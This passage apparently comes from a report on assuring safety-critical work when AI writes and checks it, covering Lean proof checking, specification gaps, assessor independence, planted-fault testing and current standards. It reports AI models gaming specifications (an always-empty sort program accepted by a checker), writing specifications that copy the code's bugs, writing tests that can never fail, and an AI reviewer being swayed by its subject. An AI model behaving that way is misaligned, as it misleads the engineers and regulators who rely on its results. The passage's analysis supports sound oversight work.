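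This means the check doesn't depend on who produced the work. Anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules without knowing whether an expert or a lucky guesser filled it in. A well-put explanation may sway an AI auditor, as in Strange Loop Canon's experiment, but it has no effect on the kernel.

The largest public test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

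1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export contained no running code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

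Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgment, and it concerns the statement, not the 17 million lines. The others need only computing time. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein each also used an AI coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, to run the checks. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude had written one of the checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision. So the same company's AI helped to find the proof, write a checker and run the checks, which sounds like circular assurance.

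Nobody has to take Claude's word for the result. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks, and checkers written by other people also accepted the proof. Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's official kernel has checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an out-of-date version of nanoda through two unrelated bugs, since fixed. Paulson (2026) said in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, although he had not seen an AI agent exploit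 one without being asked to.

Lean's developers responded by targeting the weaknesses that two checkers might share. Because con-leche has its own proof, any remaining errors are probably in the software that compiles and runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, which is a better reason for a second checker than a general hope that two will disagree when one is wrong.

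Machine checking can also expose errors that human reviewers missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports mostly minor mistakes in the published work, but also 34 "noteworthy deviations" that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route from the published argument. The classification still holds, but these problems had remained through several decades of expert review.

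A proof can be correct without helping anyone understand why the result holds. Two days after Alpöge released the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide to the argument, still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Similarly, a brake supplier could have a valid proof about its controller but no engineer who understands why the design works.

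### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement. It cannot tell whether the statement is the one people care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A direct translation into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, so the mistake would show only when an attempt to prove it failed.

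The statement of the group classification is much harder to check, since it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works, because if one group were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. A working proof isn't similar evidence that a brake specification is right, because leaving out a hazard usually makes the specification easier to prove.

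Suppose the supplier gives the anti-lock controller a single rule, which is to release a wheel's brake exactly when the sensor reading is below half the car's speed. An AI writes this program and proves that it obeys the rule for every possible pair of numbers:

`release = (reading < car_speed / 2)`

A broken sensor reads 0 while the vehicle is moving at 100 km/h. Since 0 is less than 50, the program releases a brake that the driver needs. The proof is still correct, because the rule does not cover broken sensors.

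An engineer who has thought about broken sensors could tighten the rule so that the controller may release the brake only if the reading also fell no faster than a real wheel can slow down. The old program breaks the tighter rule, so nobody can prove that the program complies, and the supplier has to change the code. A proof gives excellent protection against a hazard once someone has thought of the hazard and stated it precisely.

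AI models exploit gaps in specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires the result to contain a number exactly when that number is in the original list and appears once in the result. An empty list meets this requirement, since no number appears in it. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

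A proof can also come with almost no specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a verifier will accept a specification that guarantees nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found this on a large scale when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code. On one set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs guaranteed nothing about their results, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The other 3.4% may still have proved something useful. The method's own example did not include guarantees about results either, so the figures are better evidence of what "verified" can mean than of what Claude can do.

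Vempaty and colleagues built a method that always ties the proof to a specification, and a simple program can confirm that link in under 10 milliseconds. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks. A certificate could at least be required to pass that check, but someone would still have to judge what the specification says.

### Who should write the specification

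A model that sees the code before writing a specification may simply describe the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave GPT-5.5 a program that computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. The model wrote a specification that required the result to equal the same formula, and the verifier proved this at once. The formula was right, but a wrong formula in the program would also have passed if the model had copied it into the specification.

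Wang and colleagues then gave three models 903 faulty programs and their written requirements, without saying the programs were faulty. Each model produced a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of GPT-5.5's other attempts were invalid, wrong or too complex to classify, though some of the complex ones may have been sound. In 33 cases, however, the faulty program passed verification, and in 27 of these the specification repeated the program's mistake. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so today's models might do considerably better.

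Hiding the code makes it harder for a model to write specifications that pass verification. On correct programs, 37% of GPT-5.5's specifications passed when it saw only the code, compared with 10% when it saw the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs but not the code. The verifier needs intermediate steps, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats, which a model can hardly supply without seeing the code.

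A sensible compromise is to split the work. One person or model uses only the requirement to state what the program must do, and the supplier then freezes that statement. Another model can see the code and write the intermediate steps, which the verifier will check anyway. Wang and colleagues tried a looser version, in which the model started with the requirement alone but could revise its specification after seeing the code. This change by itself made almost no difference on faulty programs, with 680 successes in 2,709 attempts instead of 676.

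People write poor specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of 161 human-written specifications for short programs. They judged 80 arguably wrong, and the people who published the set accepted every finding. The best agent wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the tasks, although that figure depends largely on the agents' own judgment. An engineer should have an AI look for gaps in a specification before agreeing to it.

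A supplier could have an AI translate the written safety argument in its assurance case into Lean and report that the argument "passed". But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a valid Lean proof need not follow the written argument it supposedly translates. The pass would establish only that the Lean version is valid, and the written argument the assessor reads could still be flawed.

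Proofs work very well within their limits. AI agents built a data-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the program with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program itself, but it did find one in the Lean software that runs it, which the proof had assumed was correct. It also found a way to crash an archive reader that nobody had verified. The tester had first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was sound and give up early.

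### Evidence the supplier does not control

A proof covers numbers inside a computer, so to find out whether the brake works, the assessor needs information that did not come through the supplier's documents.

| Measure | What the assessor can do | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Recalculate results from the original measurements | Engineers who can interpret them | The supplier leaves out failed runs |
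| Repeated measurement | Compare a random sample with the supplier's results | Test equipment and staff | A few false results escape the sample |
| Site inspection | See whether the equipment and procedures exist as described | Experts' time and travel | A supplier with advance notice prepares for the visit |
| Direct access to the system | Choose the inputs and cause faults on purpose | Security and confidentiality arrangements | The test unit differs from the one on sale |

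Raw logs are the cheapest of these, and AI can help a lot in reading them. The assessor should also receive a list of every test run, with each run added automatically when it starts. Otherwise a supplier that ran 100 tests could submit only the 95 that went well, and even a perfect analysis of those 95 would be misleading.

An assessor who repeats a random sample of a supplier's tests is more likely to catch widespread false reporting than to catch a single false result. Suppose a supplier reports 200 test results, 10 of them false, and the assessor repeats 20 tests chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the false results is about 66%. If only one result is false, the chance is 10%. The assessor should therefore always repeat the few tests on which the safety case most depends, and choose the rest at random.

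The most developed proposal on access concerns the companies that build the most capable AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell the reader of an audit how far to trust it:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers of leading models.
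- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet.

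Depending on the level, auditors would inspect the models' internals, examine training and company records, and interview staff. Especially sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it. The proposal also suggests AI-written summaries of information that a company cannot share directly. If the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor is again reading the company's account, so the auditor should choose the tool and run it on the original data.

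A brake certificate could use similar levels. The lowest level would mean that the assessor had read the supplier's reports. A higher level would mean that the assessor had recalculated the results from raw logs and tested a controller bought from ordinary stock. A car maker could then distinguish between two certificates that now look the same. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Findings about the brake controller should lapse when it gets a new sensor or software version.

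### Appointing and paying the assessor

Brake suppliers could adopt a version of the Gujarat reforms, which removed most of the false reporting there. They would pay into a common pool, and its managers would choose a qualified assessor at random and pay a fixed fee. In a random sample of cases, the managers would also send a second assessor to redo part of the work.

The fixed fee removes the reason to please the supplier, but it creates a reason to do as little as possible. Suppose an assessor saves €20,000 by skipping tests. If the pool back-checks one assessment in five, and a back-check detects skipped tests half the time, the chance of getting caught is 10%, so the penalty would have to exceed €200,000 to make skipping tests unprofitable on average. Loss of accreditation could easily cost an assessor that much, whereas returning the fee would not. More frequent back-checks would allow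 a smaller penalty.

Liability can keep the threat in place for faults that surface years later. But assessors who fear lawsuits may narrow what their reports cover or refuse difficult products. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Random assignment also works poorly when only three firms understand the technology and two of them advise the supplier's competitors. Rules on disclosure and on moving between industry and audit jobs may then be more practical. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, and also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Someone would also need to watch the pool's managers, since the supplier could try to influence them instead of the auditors.

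The people who set up an AI reviewer can have an interest in what it finds, so the assessor should choose the model and write its instructions without input from the supplier. Strange Loop Canon suggests that once an AI reviewer has objected that a claim lacks support, it should drop the objection only if the author supplies evidence or the reviewer explicitly withdraws the requirement and gives a reason. The post acknowledges that this may be too strict, because a better explanation of the same facts can sometimes settle a question. A human assessor could decide those cases.

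The few failures that remained after the reminder to stay independent occurred mostly when the defending system could see the auditor's full reasoning. The assessor might do better to tell the supplier which claim lacks support and keep the rest of the reasoning private.

### Planted-fault tests

A planted-fault test measures a reviewer's miss rate by inserting known faults into the material under review. Several of the code studies described earlier used this method, and an assessor could use it on safety files. Someone inserts the faults into copies of real files, mixes these with unaltered files and gives them all to the reviewer without saying which are which. The unaltered files show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

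A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer misses a share m of all faults, the chance that it finds all of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For 50 faults and no misses,

(1 − m)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The reviewer's true miss rate could therefore be as high as almost 6%. With two misses out of 50, it could be as high as about 12%. The reviewer would have to find 299 planted faults without a miss to support a claim that it misses no more than 1%.

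These bounds hold only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose 45 of the 50 are easy, such as missing test reports, and five are omitted hazards. If the reviewer finds them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for omitted hazards is 45%, because the test contained only five. The results should list the hard faults separately.

Omitted hazards also take the most work to plant. To remove the broken sensor from a safety file, someone has to delete it from the hazard analysis and then delete every requirement, test and link that mentions it, so that the remaining documents agree. Past recalls and faults that earlier reviewers missed are good sources of realistic examples. AI may easily find faults that an AI wrote, and 50 versions of the same mistake are worth little more than one. The organisers must keep the collection secret and refresh it, or suppliers and model developers could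 prepare for it. They also need strict controls to stop a deliberately faulty file from reaching production.

The same test can measure how often two reviewers miss the same fault. Each reviews the same files without seeing the other's results. Suppose there are 200 planted faults, and the results are as follows:

| | Second reviewer finds it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer finds it** | 171 | 9 |
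| **First reviewer misses it** | 9 | 11 |

Each reviewer misses 20 faults (10%), including 11 (5.5%) that both miss. The earlier formula for joint misses gives a correlation of 0.5. The assessor can compare possible second reviewers this way, including a person, another vendor's model or an engineer with a test car, and choose the one that shares the fewest misses with the first reviewer.

If two reviewers both find all 50 faults in the same test set, the upper bound on their joint miss rate is about 6%. Multiplying their individual bounds to claim a rate of 0.3% would be a mistake, because that calculation assumes the reviewers' misses are independent, which the test should establish.

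### A redesigned chain for the brake controller

Burns and colleagues' workshop recommends developing AI that produces code along with a formal proof. The chain below uses such AI where it helps and adds steps that do not rely on it.

| Step | What AI does | What must not depend on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the assessor | Nothing | The pool draws the assessor by lot and pays a fixed fee |
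| Hazard analysis | Each side's AI looks for gaps in that side's own list | Engineers on each side write their lists before seeing an AI's or each other's |
| Specification | The supplier's AI drafts formal rules from the requirements, and the assessor's AI looks for dangerous behaviour they would allow | Engineers on both sides agree what each rule means, including its units and limits |
| Code and proof | The supplier's AI writes both | The assessor runs a fixed proof checker against the agreed rules |
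| Tests on the car | AI suggests faults to try and analyses the logs | The assessor's engineer causes the faults and measures the results with separate equipment |
| Document review | AI on both sides reads every page | The assessor decides disputed objections from the original evidence |
| Testing the reviewers | AI helps to prepare planted faults | The pool chooses them from real failures and counts the misses |
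| Decision | AI lists unresolved objections | The assessor accepts or rejects the controller and states what access the decision rests on |

The supplier and the assessor could even use the same model for the document review, although the planted-fault results might be a reason not to.

Three of the faults described earlier show how one step can catch what another misses. If the supplier's hazard analysis omits the broken sensor, the assessor's separate list may include it, and unplugging a sensor on the car would reveal the problem even if neither list did. If the model misreads the 10-millisecond timeout as 100, the proof fails, because the agreed rule sets it at 10 milliseconds. The proof may rest on a wrong assumption about the timer that ticks only once every 10 milliseconds, and so miss that fault, but the test on the car would catch it.

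Some hazards could still get through. If a sensor fails only when it is both hot and wet, and neither side thinks of this, nobody will write a rule or a test for it. The chain also costs more than a few days with a checklist, and a small supplier may not be able to pay for all of it. In that case the tests on the car should come first. They cover far fewer situations than a proof, but they could expose all three faults, whereas the proof would reliably catch only the misread timeout.

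## What do regulators and standards require today?

No regulator yet requires the full chain described for the brake controller, but existing rules cover parts of it. Most of these rules make a company or a named professional responsible for the evidence, whatever tool produced or checked it. Few rules are written specifically for language models, and most of those are guidance or drafts.

These documents differ in legal force. A regulation binds a company directly, while a technical standard such as ISO 26262 usually matters because customers demand it in contracts or an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the law. Ellims notes that the documents required under the binding UN rules on brakes and steering correspond closely to those in ISO 26262, so a car maker can't simply ignore the standard.

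### When a safety standard trusts a tool

Tool qualification is the process that allows engineers, under a safety standard, to rely on a tool's output without fully checking each result. It applies to the tools they use to build a product, such as code generators. The main standards have different rules for tools that write and tools that check.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires developers to qualify a tool that replaces or reduces a required step, unless someone verifies the tool's output as the standard specifies. A companion document, DO-330, sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1 because it can put a fault into the aircraft. A tool that only checks code can miss a fault but can't create one, so it usually needs just TQL-5. The level can rise to TQL-4 if the developer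 also uses its results to justify skipping a different step.

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the developer first assesses whether an error by a tool could introduce a fault into the vehicle or leave one undetected. If so, the developer then assesses how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. The tool needs no qualification if there is high confidence that it would. Otherwise the developer has to show that the tool is reliable, for example by testing it or examining how its maker developed it.

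IEC 61508 Part 3 uses three classes of software tools. A text editor is T1, a testing tool is T2, and a tool whose output can end up in the running program is T3.

| Standard | AI that writes code | AI that reviews code | How to avoid formal qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on how critical the software is | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some cases | Verify all of the tool's output as the standard requires |
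| ISO 26262 Part 8 | Depends on how likely other steps are to catch its errors | The same | Justify high confidence that other steps will catch its errors |
| IEC 61508 Part 3 | T3 | T2 | For T3, use other effective measures against faults the tool causes |

### Why full verification moves the burden

The exemption for verified output makes sense because a fault that a tool introduces can hurt someone only if it stays in the product. If people check every line of AI-written code as thoroughly as the standard requires for human-written code, how the model produced the code matters much less.

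But the developer then gets no credit for the tool, and the verifier must do all the work. If a careful reviewer can verify 500 lines of code a day and a model writes 5,000, the reviewer needs ten days to check one day's output, however good the model is.

A supplier might therefore want a second model to do the review. If nobody repeats that review, the second model counts as a checking tool and must itself be qualified. On paper, these standards already block the simplest form of circular assurance, in which one unqualified model writes the code and another approves it.

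These requirements are weaker against correlated errors. The lower bar for checking tools is reasonable if a checker's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes. But a developer who has tested an AI reviewer only on other people's code could honestly claim high confidence in it, even if it shares many of the author's blind spots.

DO-178C also requires independent verification for many steps in critical software. It defines this as verification by someone other than the developer of the item, and it allows a tool to be used in place of that person. The definition predates language models and doesn't address whether the same model may both write an item and check it.

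A qualified AI code writer seems a long way off. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for a company that sells AI tools for this kind of work, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. However, TQL-5 mainly requires evidence that a tool does its stated job where the developer uses it, and requires little evidence about how its maker built it. A narrow AI checker might therefore qualify long before an AI code writer does.

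Until then, Seres recommends tracing every AI-generated item and recording whether someone has reviewed it. In one of the presentation's examples, an engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. The model's test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so the test can never fail. A reviewer who knows that AI wrote the test has a reason to look for this flaw.

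### Can AI-written code meet the standards?

In July 2025, in the exchange that Ellims joined, Peter Ladkin considered whether code developed by a language model could satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262. His quick answer was "no". The standards require a long list of documents, he said, and a model might hallucinate having produced them all, but no human would take that claim seriously. As far as he knew, none of the standards provided for such code.

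Ladkin is clearly right about a model working alone. Ladkin's argument is weaker if a model drafts the code and people produce the required evidence, because the standards have long allowed unqualified tools when people verify their output. Seres's presentation proposed this route for DO-178C two months later. A workshop held by Burns and colleagues later called for AI that also proves its code. Neither the proposal nor the call shows that an authority has certified AI-written code.

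A new technical specification on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may eventually settle some of this. Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with systems such as the brake controller. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification's scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which would cover AI as both author and checker. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes the specification's predecessor, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, as guidance with no mandatory requirements.

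The specification is unfinished. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Companies therefore can't yet rely on the specification, including anything it will say in an annex about AI tools. Ladkin described the work as mainly about enclosing neural networks safely within critical systems, so it may cover AI-written evidence fairly briefly.

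Aviation authorities have also concentrated on AI inside the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning are both non-binding and deal mainly with AI in aircraft and aviation operations. The European agency proposed more formal guidance in late 2025, again on making AI systems themselves trustworthy. DO-178C remains the main reference for AI-written code that an aircraft runs as ordinary software, and both authorities accept it as a way to comply with their rules.

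NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist for crewed spaceflight, asks for approval data for every use of AI in flight software. It also asks for the source code, test results and independent verifiers' reports. The checklist isn't aimed at AI-written evidence, but an assessor with all this material would have far greater independence of information than one who reads only a summary.

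### Medicines: a binding duty and an unfinished ban

The clearest binding duty, which Purolea's quality unit neglected, is in US drug manufacturing. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The regulation doesn't mention AI, but the FDA added in its letter to Purolea that if the company resumes production, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

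A warning letter doesn't create a new regulation, but it shows other manufacturers how the FDA interprets the existing one. The review duty falls on the side that writes the compliance evidence, since the quality unit belongs to the manufacturer. The letter doesn't specify how thorough the human review must be or whether the reviewer may use another AI model to help.

The rule also covers only manufacturing. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications dealt with models that produce data or analysis for a regulatory decision. It expressly excluded using AI to draft a submission where this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of results. A clinical study report drafted by AI could easily fall under that exclusion, although an error in it might well affect how the FDA views the results.

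A draft European guideline is much stricter. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, put *Annex 22* out for consultation in July 2025. It says that manufacturers should not use language models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff should always be responsible for making sure a model's output is suitable. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the annex as a new part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice.

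The ban on language models may be dropped. The consultation showed support for allowing them, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing its position. The EMA held a two-day workshop in the summer of 2026 to collect expert evidence. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting that June, give early 2027 as the annex's expected publication date. Until then the annex is a draft, and manufacturers that plan around its current wording risk a final version that is stricter or more permissive.

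Some of the draft's less noticed clauses bear more directly on circular assurance. They were written for simpler models that always give the same output for the same input, but the ideas would suit a language model too:

- Test data must be independent of the data used to develop the model, and staff who have seen the test data should not help to train the same model. If a small company can't avoid this, they should work in a pair with a colleague who hasn't seen it.
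- The draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or the correct answers for a test.
- A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well its people were doing before.
- If a company tests a model less because a person will check the output, it must monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process.

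The last of these treats human review as something that can fail and needs measuring, which is better than just requiring a signature. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious its manufacturing deviations were, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, it looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every deviation medium or low, though some should have been high.

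Each rating looked plausible by itself, so the people approving them noticed nothing. The pattern appeared only when the company compared several months of ratings by site. The company would have complied throughout with a rule that a human must approve every output.

### Auditors' own use of AI

Financial audit has the most detailed guidance on AI as a checker. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, published this guidance in March 2026 to explain how firms can use AI tools while meeting existing auditing standards. The FRC describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The FRC was not responding to known deficiencies in audits, according to Barbour's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (2026).

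The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists ways to reduce the risk that an auditor's AI tool gives a bad answer. Firms can design the tool carefully, test it before use, train their staff and have people review the output. One design measure is to have one language model review another's work. The FRC says that different models can have different capabilities and biases, so a second model may find problems the first missed. It adds that even the same model can give a "meaningful review" of its own output if the firm prompts it with different priorities.

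The evidence on correlated errors supports the first claim better than the second. In Song's small study, Claude did hardly any better when it reviewed its own work in a new conversation than in the original one. Different instructions might help more than a new conversation, but a firm should test this before counting it as a safeguard. However, the FRC presents AI review as one measure among several and expects firms to test the whole tool on ordinary, unusual and known problem cases.

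How much human review remains depends on the task. The guidance works through two hypothetical examples. In one, a model summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor identify risks, and the auditor must still read the minutes. In the other, a model helps the auditor choose which sales contracts to examine:

1. The model extracts passages that may signal a risk, such as terms about refunds or bonuses.
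2. It evaluates the passages that need judgment, and refers a case to a person if it is unsure.
3. An ordinary program turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
4. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold, and checks that the overall selection fits what the audit team knows about the company.

Nobody routinely reviews how the tool classified each contract, but the audit can still be better than one that uses a random sample. Suppose 60 of 1,000 contracts are risky and the tool selects 100, including 48 of the risky ones. A random sample of 100 would include about six risky contracts. The FRC accepts this reasoning, and says a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a serious misstatement.

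The other 12 risky contracts could be missed. The model refers a contract to a person only when its confidence is low, so a high-confidence mistake goes undetected unless another audit procedure catches it. The FRC does tell auditors to watch for signs that the tool is sorting contracts badly, which they might notice while testing the 100 they have.

The guidance concerns the auditor's tools. It warns that misleading or incomplete source material can lead to bad output, but it doesn't treat client evidence written by AI as a separate risk. If the client used a model to draft the board minutes and the auditor used the same model to summarise them, both could follow the rules that apply to them without knowing that the other had used it.

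The FRC's earlier guidance, *AI in Audit*, says that a firm's audit file must document automated tools that use AI, in line with the British auditing standard on documentation. This documentation would help an inspector reviewing the file later, but the public doesn't see audit files.

In November, the FRC also warned audit firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients additional services, according to *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026). An auditor who hopes to sell a client an AI product has another reason to keep that client happy, which could compromise the auditor's independence.

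In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has binding rules on technology in audits, but none written mainly for language models. In 2024 it adopted amendments on audit procedures that use technology to analyse electronic information. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Among other things, auditors must evaluate the reliability of information that a company received from outside and gave them electronically. The amendments therefore cover the auditor's analysis and some of the client's evidence, but they don't require anyone to find out whether a language model wrote that evidence.

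### What will change for SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports. Members of its SOC 2 working group were worried about fast, templated reports before the Delve allegations. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, they describe software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, one of the members, says some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo.

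Regulators and standard-setters want accounting firms to apply existing rules. An accountant's independence may be in doubt if a vendor promises clients a favourable result, and the accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on their behalf. These duties cover independence of interest fairly well, if someone enforces them. The AICPA is also exploring a quality centre whose members could display a badge, which would help buyers only if the AICPA checked the members' work.

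In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new "points of focus" on AI, including governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs. Comments are due by 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier.

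These additions would help an auditor ask whether the examined company controls the AI it uses, such as a customer service chatbot. The disclosure point could conceivably extend to security policies that a model wrote for the audit, but that isn't its obvious purpose. The proposals, as Umesh describes them, also don't limit the auditor's own use of AI, so an auditor could use a model to judge whether the client governs its models properly.

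### Nuclear applications

The NRC's long-standing rules apply to AI-written applications as they do to any other. 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information an applicant submits to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Appendix B to Part 50 requires someone other than the original designer to check safety-related designs, although that person can work for the same company. An applicant therefore could not excuse a confused safety limit by blaming Gordian. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, so the wording of these duties may change.

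The NRC promises, as agency policy, to keep a human in the loop when it uses AI itself, but an applicant can't easily tell which parts of a review SimplifAI affected.

Britain relies on a general duty too. A standard condition of nuclear site licences requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. In 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles on developing AI for nuclear applications. The principles are not binding and mainly concern AI systems that operators might use at a plant. They would be a sensible basis for rules on AI-written applications.

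### Outside auditors for AI developers

The companies that build the models have recently agreed to be audited themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The audits are a voluntary commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

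The deadline leaves little time to set up anything like the access that Brundage and colleagues propose. It is also unclear whether the accord restricts the auditors' own use of AI. This matters more in AI than in other industries, because an auditor who wants a capable AI assistant will probably end up using a model from one of the companies under audit. An auditor who used an OpenAI model to examine OpenAI would have a conflict of interest as well as a problem of shared errors. Using a competitor's model would avoid the most obvious conflict but might create another.

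### Disclosure and shared errors

The table shows whose use of AI each regime covers. Where a rule doesn't mention AI, it shows whose work the rule covers.

| Regime | Status | Author or checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool qualification in DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 | Standards, often required by contract or accepted by authorities | Both, within the developer's process |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Both |
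| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Binding | Author |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft | Author |
| FRC guidance | Guidance on existing standards | Checker |
| PCAOB amendments | Binding | Checker, including how it treats some client evidence |
| New SOC 2 criteria | Draft | Examined company |
| NRC rules on accuracy and design checks | Binding | Author |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not clear for auditors' tools |

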